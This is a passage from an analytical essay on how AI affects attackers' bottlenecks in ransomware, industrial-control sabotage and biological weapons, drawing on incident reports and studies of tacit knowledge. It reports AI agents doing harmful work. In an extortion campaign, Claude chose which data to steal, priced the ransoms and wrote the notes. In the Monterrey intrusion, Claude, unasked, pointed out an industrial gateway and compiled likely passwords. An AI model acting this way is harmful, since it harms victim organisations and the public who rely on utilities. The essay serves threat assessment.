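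None of these counts is very reliable. Gangs invent victims or list old ones again, as LockBit did after the police operation, and a victim who pays promptly may never appear on a list. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, notes that tracing firms report only the payments they can establish with near certainty, so the true totals are probably higher. But negotiators' own cases also show victims refusing to pay. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reported that the share of one security company's clients who paid had fallen in a year from 50 per cent to just under 21 per cent, or about six clients out of 29. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) found that nearly 80 per cent of the company's cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without payment.

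Some gangs have stopped using ransomware. The Silent Ransom Group, whose chat logs leaked in 2026, largely gave up encrypting files and relied on stealing data, often after deceiving someone by phone. Coveware explains that this spares attackers the costly, laborious work of running ransomware across a network. If attackers can choose to do without ransomware, a shortage of it isn't holding them back.

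Skipping encryption does weaken the gangs' position, though. A company that can't use its computers may have to pay to stay in business, while one that has only had data stolen is paying for a promise it can't check. The same leak identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret, which gives future victims a reason not to pay. Coveware expects some gangs to go back to tactics with more predictable returns.

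Ransomware gangs are evidently easy to start, though hard to make profitable, and their number keeps growing. Pogorelec reported that 117 gangs claimed at least one victim in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second, and that 42 of them had never claimed one before. The 117 gangs listed a record 2,830 victims in total.

### What AI shortens

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, described two criminals who would have struggled to work as they did without it. One used Claude as an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps) to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal did not encrypt any files but threatened to publish the stolen data. Claude also chose which data to take, used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom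 notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

The other criminal, apparently based in Britain, sold ransomware on forums for $400 to $1,200 a copy. Anthropic judged that this seller could not have written or repaired the program's essential parts without Claude, so code was the bottleneck for this person and AI removed it. But established gangs already rented out better programs and leaked ones were free, so the total supply of usable ransomware may hardly have changed.

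The extortion case is more worrying because the model did work that gangs usually need several people to do. Conti employed intruders, researchers who studied victims' finances, and negotiators. Someone who can give much of that work to a model has fewer people to recruit and pay, and fewer who might leak chat logs or steal the ransom. Coveware found that "lone wolves", criminals working without a gang, were tied for the largest share of its cases in the third quarter of 2026, at 6 per cent. Coveware did not attribute this to AI, and criminals worked alone before language models existed, but we would expect this pattern if AI were replacing accomplices.

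AI also saves established gangs time. Check Point told Defense One that members of The Gentlemen, one of the most active gangs in 2026, used AI to build an internal management platform in three days. The security company ReliaQuest found that 80 per cent of ransomware groups used AI or automation, and that the average time intruders took to start spreading through a network fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 34 in 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The first figure is hard to interpret because it combines AI with automation, which criminals have used for decades. The 14 minutes saved would have made no difference at Change Healthcare, where the intruder had nine days, but they matter when defenders have already noticed an intrusion and are trying to stop it.

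AI helps less at the stages where affiliates lose their money, because it cannot prove to a victim that a gang has deleted its copies of the stolen data, or make a developer hand over an affiliate's share of the ransom. It can write more convincing threats and use stolen financial records to find the largest sum a victim could afford, which might help explain a rise in payments among victims who still pay.

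### The rise in intrusions in autumn 2026

Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September 2026 that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record number of software fixes that summer. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns since at least October in which attackers used AI at several stages, from reconnaissance to stealing data. "Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

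Japan has the most detailed figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent data leaks, counts 163 company reports of unauthorised access in May, 235 in August, 303 in September and 830 in the first sixteen days of October. The daily rate over those sixteen days was about five times September's.

The fivefold increase may overstate the growth in attacks. When a company entrusts its data to a contractor, both may report the same breach, and one break-in at a large provider can produce many reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a single attack in November that affected about 2,200 companies. It also cites a private survey that found only 237 breaches that month, 52 of them at outside providers, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. Duplicate reports could therefore explain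 much of October's jump, but they explain the steady climb before it less convincingly. The commission's counts also do not record whether attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) states only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved it.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of what changed. It reports that the NCSC found no new weaknesses being attacked and that the AI tools gave typical attackers no capability they could not already obtain. Yet the NCSC also credited the tools with "an uplift in capability", because they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failures and cost little to run. Both findings can be true if attackers were short of labour. They could already find a forgotten password or an unprotected system, but they did not have time to check every organisation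 that might have one.

Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes a case from Argentina in which an attacker chose a health-care organisation and gave an AI agent very basic instructions to find a way in. The agent succeeded after 90 minutes. This makes access, which brokers used to sell, cheaper to obtain. But someone still has to turn the intrusion into a ransom, so Johnson goes too far in writing that attackers no longer face meaningful limits on money or resources when they choose targets. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might not be so noisy.

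Cheaper access should bring more ransomware victims to negotiation, but in 2025 the share who paid fell fast enough that total payments dropped despite a record number of attacks. It is too early to tell whether that happened again in autumn 2026, because the latest payment figures stop at the end of September, when the rise had barely begun. Gangs listed fewer victims that month than in August (824 against 1,042), but they often don't name victims until negotiations have failed.

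## Attacks on industrial plants: knowledge of the machinery

A ransomware gang doesn't need to know what its victim makes, because the same program can be used against a hospital or a cement plant. Such an attack can still shut down an industrial operation, as it did at Colonial Pipeline, where the affiliate needed no knowledge of pipelines.

Breaking a chosen machine is harder, largely because engineers design plants to survive mishaps such as operator errors, failed sensors and lightning strikes on power lines. A plant usually has alarms, protective devices and staff who can take over by hand. An intruder who reaches the control screens and changes settings at random will probably cause a nuisance or an automatic shutdown. To destroy a particular pump, or black out a city for a week, the intruder has to know what the equipment can't withstand, what protects it and how the operators will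 respond.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) applies the two-stage chain for industrial attacks, in which breaking into a control system completes only the first stage. The intruder then needs knowledge of the industrial process to cause the chosen damage.

Some of the knowledge needed to attack a plant is general engineering, such as what ruins a compressor, which any refrigeration engineer knows. The rest is specific to the site, such as which of forty pumps supplies the hospital or which valve has stuck for years. A language model can be trained on engineering textbooks, but it can't supply these site details unless someone gives it the plant's records.

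### Four attacks compared

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016. Triton, also called TRISIS, reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. This separate equipment shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous.

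| | Stuxnet | Ukraine, 2015 | Ukraine, 2016 | Triton, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About five years | 19 months | 31 months, including the 19 before the first attack | Possibly three years inside the company |
| People | Perhaps five to ten core programmers, plus others | About 20 during the attack | No reliable figure | One man charged, with unnamed accomplices |
| Testing | Reportedly on centrifuges like Iran's | Probably some, on communications equipment | Unclear | Probably on similar safety equipment |
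| Access | Carried into a site with no internet connection | Through office networks | Through the grid operator's network | Through the company's network |
| Intended effect | Damage centrifuges without the operators realising why | Cut off power and delay repairs | A wider blackout, probably with lasting damage | Probably physical damage, possibly deaths |
| Actual effect | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced; length of delay disputed | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Part of Kyiv without power for about 75 minutes | Two automatic shutdowns; no known damage |

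Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* gives the preparation times for Stuxnet and the Ukrainian attacks. It argues that hackers usually have to give up some speed, severity or control to get more of the others. The preparation times are elapsed time, much of which the hackers may have spent on other work. The extra twelve months before the 2016 attack are a better measure of what it required than the full 31, because the hackers had already learned a lot from the first attack.

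Symantec, one of the security companies that analysed Stuxnet, estimated that writing it might have taken five to ten core programmers about six months. That is a tenth of the operation's five years, so writing the code instantly would have made the operation only about 1.1 times as fast. This comparison is rough, because the programmers wrote several versions and probably worked at the same time as other people on the operation. But the operation also needed centrifuges for testing and a way into a guarded building, which a program that writes code does not supply.

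Triton's outcome is harder to interpret. Lee and Conway's *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* describes it as the first malware to target safety systems directly with lethal intent. The plant shut itself down, as it should when something goes wrong, so nobody found out whether the attackers could have caused the damage they apparently wanted.

### Ukraine: learning to work the controls

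The 2015 attack has the clearest timeline. Maschmeyer dates its start to May 2014, when Sandworm sent infected emails to staff at Ukrainian electricity companies. The hackers took about five months to get from office computers to the control systems, then another fourteen to learn how to operate the equipment. On 23 December 2015 they took over the controls at three companies and disconnected substations, while thousands of automated calls blocked a telephone line customers used to report faults.

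If the hackers spent all fourteen months studying, study took nearly three-quarters of the operation, and the attack would have been almost four times as fast without it. These figures are upper limits, because the hackers may have been ready well before they struck, and Lee and colleagues found only that they appeared to have been inside for more than six months. But Lee and colleagues too thought that the hackers' greatest strength, above their tools and expertise, was their ability to carry out the long reconnaissance that such a coordinated attack required.

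The hackers caused the blackout by using the companies' own control software much as an operator would. Each company had a different control system, so they had to learn three. Malicious programs helped them get in and slowed the repairs, but Lee and colleagues found that neither of the two best-known ones could have caused the blackout. The specialised code the hackers wrote, including software that permanently disabled communications equipment at substations, made recovery harder but did not switch off the power.

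The companies' staff had process knowledge too. Lee and Conway explain that the staff restored electricity within six hours because they still knew how to run the grid by hand. The companies then had to do without automated control for almost a year. The same intrusion could have caused a much longer blackout at a company whose staff had forgotten how to work without computers.

A long study stage also gives defenders time to notice the attackers. According to Maschmeyer, all the affected companies discovered the intrusion months before the blackout but none acted on it, so the hackers were mainly lucky. If AI shortened the study stage, attackers would run less risk of discovery, so their chance of success would probably rise.

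### The attack that fell short

In December 2016 Sandworm disconnected a transmission substation near Kyiv, this time using a program to do the switching. The outage began just before midnight, when most businesses were closed, and ended after 75 minutes. The attack looked like a weaker repeat of the previous year's.

SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, later concluded that the outage was meant to be only the first step in a more ambitious attack, which failed. In his assessment, the hackers tried to disrupt far more equipment than they managed to reach, and probably hoped to damage transmission equipment when the operators restored power. If that had worked, the outage might have lasted for months.

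Errors in the hackers' own software contributed to the failure, even though Sandworm had government backing, more than two years of preparation and a successful blackout behind it. This suggests that code can hold back a capable attacker, but it doesn't show that code was the bottleneck. Slowik doubted that the plan would necessarily have caused physical damage even if the software had worked, because power grids have other safeguards. We also can't neatly separate the code from the process knowledge, since a program that attacks a substation reflects its authors' beliefs about how substations work.

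NotPetya, a program that Sandworm released in 2017, was the operation that did Ukraine the most economic harm, yet it needed much less process knowledge. It destroyed data on ordinary computers and spread far beyond its intended targets. Maschmeyer estimates that it took six months to prepare and finds that it measurably reduced Ukraine's national income, which neither blackout did. So attackers who lack process knowledge may be unable to cause the damage they want but still able to do great harm.

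### When knowledge becomes code

The 2016 program did have the advantage of speed over the people who carried out the first attack. Lee and Conway say it did in 45 seconds what took 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. That saving is trivial for a single attack, since 45 minutes is less than a hundredth of one per cent of 19 months, but it could be large for an attacker with many targets. Once the knowledge of how to switch off one type of substation is in a program, the attacker can use it wherever the same equipment is installed, without training another 20 people.

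Process knowledge can therefore be written into code, which is easy to copy. Lee and Conway even say that the hackers could have used the program against every transmission substation in the world that ran the same equipment. But the program is known to have cut off power only once, and it achieved less that time than the 20 people had.

They are more worried about PIPEDREAM, a set of tools for attacking industrial equipment that investigators found before anyone used it. Earlier attackers had to tailor much of their work to one site because every plant was different. Plants in different industries increasingly buy the same components, and PIPEDREAM exploits this. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells protection against such tools, but the argument doesn't depend on his word, as standard equipment plainly makes an attacker's work easier to reuse. An attacker with a reusable tool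 must still work out what would cause serious damage at a particular plant.

Preparation times had also begun to fall before language models were widely available. A Lawfare review of the first two years of Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine found four major cyber operations that had strong, controlled effects after relatively little preparation. Some of them used insider access that Russia had gained by capturing territory. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, Sandworm caused another power cut in Ukraine. The security company Mandiant estimated that the group might have developed the industrial part of that attack in as little as two months. When a group with years of practice gets faster, AI isn't necessarily the reason.

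Other groups evidently still think this knowledge is worth the effort. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports Dragos's finding that, in 2025, several state-aligned groups began mapping how control systems regulate physical processes. They copied configuration and alarm files and identified the computers that engineers use. They would have little reason to do this if access alone were enough to cause the damage they wanted.

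### Fast16, the food plant and ZionSiphon

Three cases that became public in 2026 involved very different amounts of specialist knowledge. Symantec's *Fast16* concluded that Fast16, a sabotage program from 2005, altered the results of computer simulations used in designing nuclear weapons. The program never touched any machinery. Its developers knew which calculations mattered to a weapons designer and which to leave alone, a degree of knowledge that Symantec called unusual in any era and very unusual in 2005. They also adapted the program to as many as ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that they followed their targets' work for years.

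Even Symantec's analysts needed help to understand Fast16, and the company thanked the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies nuclear programmes, for its expertise. Many people could write software in 2005, but very few of them also understood nuclear weapon design. According to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, SentinelOne, which discovered the program, found evidence that the United States may have made it.

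Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* says that Fast16 was a contemporary of Stuxnet, not a forerunner as several headlines claimed. This fits Stuxnet's long development. The article also says that the attackers wanted to trick engineers into believing that their tests were failing. How much time the engineers lost is unknown. Symantec noted that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies in the results, and found hints that the users had gone back to an older version of their software when something seemed wrong.

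The knowledge needed for the attack on the Israeli food producer was much more ordinary. The intruder locked the operators out of the central refrigeration controller and changed its settings, which destroyed the compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. Help Net Security reports that Profero, which handled the response, attributed the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a name used by hackers working for the Iranian state.

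Few hackers probably knew the refrigeration engineering behind this attack, but refrigeration engineers commonly do, a government can hire one, and much of the material is in textbooks. A language model could therefore help fill this gap much more easily than it could replace the specialists behind Fast16, who needed to know both a secret field and the habits of a particular group of engineers.

ZionSiphon is a counterexample to the claim that code is never the obstacle. The program deleted itself before its author's knowledge of desalination could matter. Darktrace, which analysed it, thought it could have done real damage if activated, according to Help Net Security. But the program was unfinished as well as faulty, and although it could copy itself between computers, the part meant to interfere with water treatment did not work.

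If ZionSiphon was a real weapon, faulty code was the first thing that stopped it. Code was still probably not the bottleneck, because Dragos judged that the malware's author knew little about desalination. AI models have become much better at programming, so coding failures like this one should become rarer. When attackers of this kind do fail, it will then more likely be because they don't understand the plant.

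### Monterrey

The intrusion at the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility is the best-documented attempt to use a language model against an industrial target. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. In late February, the security company Gambit recovered much of the intruder's working material. It asked Dragos to help with the utility, which was one of the victims.

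Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 artifacts from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The intruder got into the utility's office network in January. They used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and do most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data and produce organised summaries in Spanish.

Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for exploring the network and stealing from it, and named it "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". Its 49 modules all used techniques that were already public. Claude kept revising the program as the intruder reported what worked and what failed. Dragos estimated that work which would normally take days or weeks took hours. A separate program for controlling infected computers went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

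The intruder was looking for data and had not asked about industrial equipment. While surveying the office network, Claude identified a server as a gateway to the utility's operational technology, classed it as an especially valuable target and recommended trying to break into it. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and assembled a list of likely passwords.

SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the intruder made two rounds of automated attempts, all of which failed, then gave up and went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the control systems or seen anything behind the gateway.

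Dragos concluded that the models had provided no new OT-specific capability but had made OT "more visible to adversaries already operating inside IT environments". It also wrote that attackers need less knowledge of OT as models get better at recognising it. This is compatible with the models adding no new capability, because an industrial engineer would have identified the gateway without Claude's help, but this intruder did not appear able to.

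The intruder failed at the gateway because the utility had a sound password. Writing 17,000 lines of code was evidently not the obstacle. We can't tell whether Claude also had the process knowledge to cause damage, because the intrusion ended before anyone needed it.

Still, a model's ability to recognise industrial equipment could matter a great deal across many intrusions, even if models never teach anyone how to damage it. Thieves who break into utilities for customer records may overlook industrial systems because they don't recognise them. If a model points these systems out every time, more thieves will try to get into them, and some may succeed because some utilities will have weaker passwords than Monterrey's.

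### The warning about Siemens controllers

By August 2026, the American government had begun to worry about more deliberate attacks, aimed at programmable logic controllers (the small industrial computers that start motors and open valves). In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the National Security Agency and four other agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write programs for breaking into Siemens controllers, and were disguising the programs as ordinary monitoring tools. The main targets included energy, water, chemical and food companies.

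The agencies judged that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to write working attack programs for industrial systems. This is direct evidence that writing code had been a meaningful obstacle for at least some attackers, although the advisory gives no figures for the time saved. Siemens responded that the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie. As in Monterrey, the attackers were using AI to exploit known weaknesses faster.

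Attackers who have a program that can change a controller's settings still have to work out which changes would do serious damage. The agencies thought that the attackers were probably still studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, chief executive of the security company Frenos, who called this the first half of an operation and said that the second half takes little effort once the first is done. The 2015 attack on Ukraine suggests otherwise. According to Maschmeyer, the hackers took far longer to learn to use the control systems than to reach them.

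Proctor could be right about attackers who have a capable model. Controllers store some process knowledge, and Help Net Security reports that intruders in a related campaign copied project files from American controllers. Engineers use such files to set out what a controller does. A model might explain in minutes files that someone without industrial training might need weeks to understand. It could then supply knowledge of a particular site, but only after the intruder had obtained the files.

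*AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) describes a similar change in how attackers learn about equipment. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could attack it. Other experts told Sabin that AI reduces the time and expertise this takes. Manuals are an example of text that was already available but took effort to use.

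The physical effects were small at that point. Dozens of American water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions that summer, and in some towns the attackers affected water pressure, so officials advised residents to boil their water. The Telegraph reported that hackers backed by Iran had also shut down a British power plant for four days, without affecting the country's wider supply. The limited damage might mean that the attackers lacked process knowledge, or that they weren't yet trying to do more because they were preparing for a later attack, as the American agencies believed of the Siemens campaign.

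### Plans and laboratory tests

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, October 2026) describes a test in which Frenos tried to measure how well ten unnamed models could plan such attacks. Researchers gave the models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach particular objectives. The test included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan.

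Three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of their attempts. The others did far worse, including three that Frenos considered frontier models.

| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | Roughly 90% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three other models classed as frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The low scores are difficult to interpret without the models' names. A model might fail because it doesn't understand industrial systems, or because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. Low scores caused by refusals would be much less reassuring, because attackers may find a way round them. Frenos also used a relatively simple setup and thought that better tools could raise the scores.

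A plan that looks complete can still fail when carried out, because a diagram is out of date or an operator notices something odd. The researchers also supplied information about the targets, which real attackers have to find for themselves and which took Sandworm many months to gather. Frenos sells security testing for industrial systems, so it benefits if utilities find these results alarming. The results may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to want the models named and the test repeated by someone else.

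Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports another test that month, in which Booz Allen, an American consulting company, put AI agents into an isolated industrial laboratory. The agents went beyond planning and moved physical equipment. They met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a compromised system at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

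Sandworm took about five months to carry out a similar attack in Ukraine. The comparison exaggerates how much faster the agents were, because Sandworm's hackers were working inside real companies and had reasons to be patient. But Booz Allen's result is good evidence that models can do more than write about industrial attacks. Agents had already completed long attacks on simulated office networks, and Booz Allen's agents also found their way around industrial systems they had not seen before.

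The result is weaker evidence about process knowledge. Moving a piece of equipment shows that an agent can control it, and the attackers in Ukraine needed to do little more than that to cut off power. Destroying a chosen machine while its protective systems are working is harder. A laboratory is also probably tidier than a plant that people have repaired and altered for thirty years, where the staff may never have written down some of what they know.

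*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report from the previous month that Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking controllers used by water utilities. This report and the two October tests make it likely that the best models have a fair amount of general process knowledge. The tests are weaker evidence of how much a model would help someone who still had to find out how a real plant differed from the textbook.

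Before ChatGPT existed, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that machine learning would instead make advanced attackers more successful against industrial systems, but would not improve the operations of less sophisticated attackers. CSET was considering models trained on records from the target plant to predict how the plant would behave. The technique suited attackers who were already skilled, because they would first have to steal the records and then know how to use them.

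A general-purpose language model has much of its knowledge built in, and anyone can ask it questions in ordinary language. That is probably why the forecast has been inaccurate for the early stages of an attack. The Monterrey intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of OT and still got as far as trying passwords on an industrial gateway. The forecast may still be right about the final stage. The company that investigated the 2026 attackers known to have destroyed machinery says they worked for a state, and nobody has shown that a model taught them how to do it.

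## Tacit knowledge: what cannot be learned from text

Manuals and project files contain much of the knowledge that attackers of industrial systems lack. But some researchers argue that the main obstacle to making biological weapons is a lack of tacit knowledge, which cannot be learned from text. If they are right, better instructions add little danger, whether they come from an AI or a library.

### From Polanyi to a laser

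The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but usually can't say how. In a 1962 paper, Polanyi explained that we know some things only by relying on them while we attend to something else. A pianist relies on finger movements while listening to the music, and may stumble when thinking about the fingers instead.

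In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) looked for the effect in working laboratories by following the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The laser was a convenient case because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke, so nobody could mistake a failure for a success. The work was also manageable, since anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

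In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited and telephoned a laboratory that already had the laser, or had taken on someone who came from one. Another British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work or explain why it failed, and gave up.

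In an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one of the details that people missed. The wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode had to be short. A circuit diagram doesn't show wire length, so people who worked from the diagram left the heavy capacitor on the bench and used a wire that was too long. People who had seen a working laser built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

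Written information could also make building a laser look harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found the electrodes impossible to machine. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

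This is good evidence that the published text was not enough to build the laser, but weaker evidence that no text could have been enough. The advice to keep the wire short fits in a sentence, and some of the help was given in words, over the telephone. The early articles were mainly meant to claim the discovery, and some scientists deliberately held things back. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins accepted that somebody might yet build the laser from published sources.

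A later case is harder to explain by details left out of the written account. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes an experiment on how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had reported results up to eight times better than anyone in the West could get. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, then hosted a Moscow physicist in their laboratory for a week, and still could not reproduce the results. They succeeded in June 1999, during another of his visits.

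Some of what the Glasgow team learned was easy to write down, such as hanging the crystal from a much shorter thread. They also learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days after they would once have accepted the result. Someone could have told them by email to be patient, but they might not have believed so much patience was worthwhile. After watching the Moscow physicist work, they trusted him, even when he admitted that a crystal they had spent three weeks testing was not as good as he had told them.

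### Could the world forget how to build the bomb?

Knowledge that exists only in people can die with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this could happen to some of the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons. The physics will stay in textbooks, but designing a weapon also takes skill and judgement that designers learn from each other. If design work stopped and the designers had no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in the qualified sense that anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing them than to copying them.

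The historical evidence in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* concerns countries that tried to copy the first American design. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

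Designers at the two main American weapons laboratories used computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted in interviews that these did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast.

The Soviet case doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because producing plutonium in a country ruined by war was itself a huge effort. We also don't know how long the work would have taken without Fuchs's documents. The British case is more puzzling, because Britain had people with first-hand experience. Perhaps a few scientists could bring back only a small part of what several thousand people at Los Alamos had learned, or perhaps Britain was mainly short of money and industry. Ritchie (2023) later broadened the argument in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating the loss of skill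 as one part of dismantling a system of materials, abilities and institutions.

MacKenzie and Spinardi cautioned that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. The need for tacit knowledge may therefore protect us much better against a refined weapon than against a crude one.

### Four kinds of unwritten knowledge

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters greatly to the AI question.

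Collins came to think that the single term "tacit knowledge" had caused confusion, and in a later book divided it into three kinds. These are knowledge that people could describe if they made the effort, physical skills that they can't explain, and knowledge that belongs to a society, such as the rules of its language. For analysing attacks, it helps to divide the first kind in two and to replace the society with a team.

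| Kind of knowledge | Harmless example | What a language model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has written it down | A pastry recipe leaves out that the butter must be cold | Often supply it |
| Hard to put into words | When bread dough has been kneaded enough | Suggest signs to look for |
| Bodily skill | Balancing on a bicycle | Coach someone who practises |
| Held by a team | How a restaurant kitchen copes with a busy night | Advise the team, but not replace its shared experience |

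A model can often fill a gap in a written method because other documents cover the missing point or because the point follows from general principles. Electronics textbooks explain the effect of a long wire, so a model might well have suggested that as the problem to someone whose laser didn't work. The user still has to tell it local details, such as which loaves burn in a particular oven.

To learn something that is hard to put into words, a person has to connect a description with a sensation. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, mentions that biologists sometimes say their cells look happy. They would struggle to explain what they mean to someone who hasn't seen many cells. Models that accept photographs may help more with this than text could.

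An accurate description of a skill may not be enough to pass it on. The correct rule for balancing a bicycle is to steer towards the side you are falling to, but nobody learns to ride by reading it. Yet most children learn fairly quickly. A skill that cannot be taught in writing may therefore be only a weak barrier, if people can pick it up with some practice.

Team knowledge differs from individual skill because no single person has all of it. A cook in a good kitchen can tell when a colleague is about to need help, and the colleague relies on getting it without asking. A model can write their rota or explain a dish to them, but they still have to learn to work together.

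### The case that tacit knowledge protects us

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases her argument about biological weapons partly on interviews with scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes. It appears in the Hear This Idea interview and in an article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Its main steps are roughly these:

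1. The equipment and materials mostly have legitimate uses and are on general sale, so a shortage of them doesn't explain why so few programmes succeeded.
2. A written method contains only part of what its authors know, and its users must adapt it to their own laboratory.
3. People pass on much of the rest by working side by side, and some of it belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team splits up.
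4. Expertise in civilian biology doesn't transfer easily to weapons, and expertise with one organism doesn't transfer easily to another.
5. A weapon needs different skills at each stage of development, and a group that has to stay secret will find it harder to learn them.

She concludes that instructions alone will not get an attacker very far, even when AI has written them. A novice can't tell which parts of a model's answer are wrong, and correct instructions don't give anyone practical skill.

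The second and third steps have the best support. They agree with Collins's laser study, and Soviet factories that had detailed instructions still needed the weapons' designers to help in person. The first step is less certain, because governments and terrorists may have had other reasons for not building these weapons, including not wanting them.

For the fourth and fifth steps, she describes asking a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon. At first he said it would be easy, but when she asked him to go through the whole process, at each stage he thought of something else they would need to know. By the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. Former American scientists did much the same. Experts evidently forget how much they know, which is a good reason to distrust their first answers. But we can't tell from a list of what someone needs to know how long each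 item takes to learn.

The state programmes also wanted weapons that armies could rely on. MacKenzie and Spinardi's caveat about short cuts may apply here too, so the history of these programmes may overstate the skill a less ambitious attacker needs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could fairly answer that terrorist groups have usually failed completely, even with more modest aims.

### Brent and McKelvey's reply

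In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the idea that tacit knowledge is a dependable barrier. They think this idea gives people a false sense of security when they assess AI models.

Brent and McKelvey begin with a man who had no formal scientific training but completed a long and demanding chemical project for a terrorist attack. He learned mostly from the internet, and his notes show him choosing between methods and dealing with one unexpected problem after another. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, they say his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

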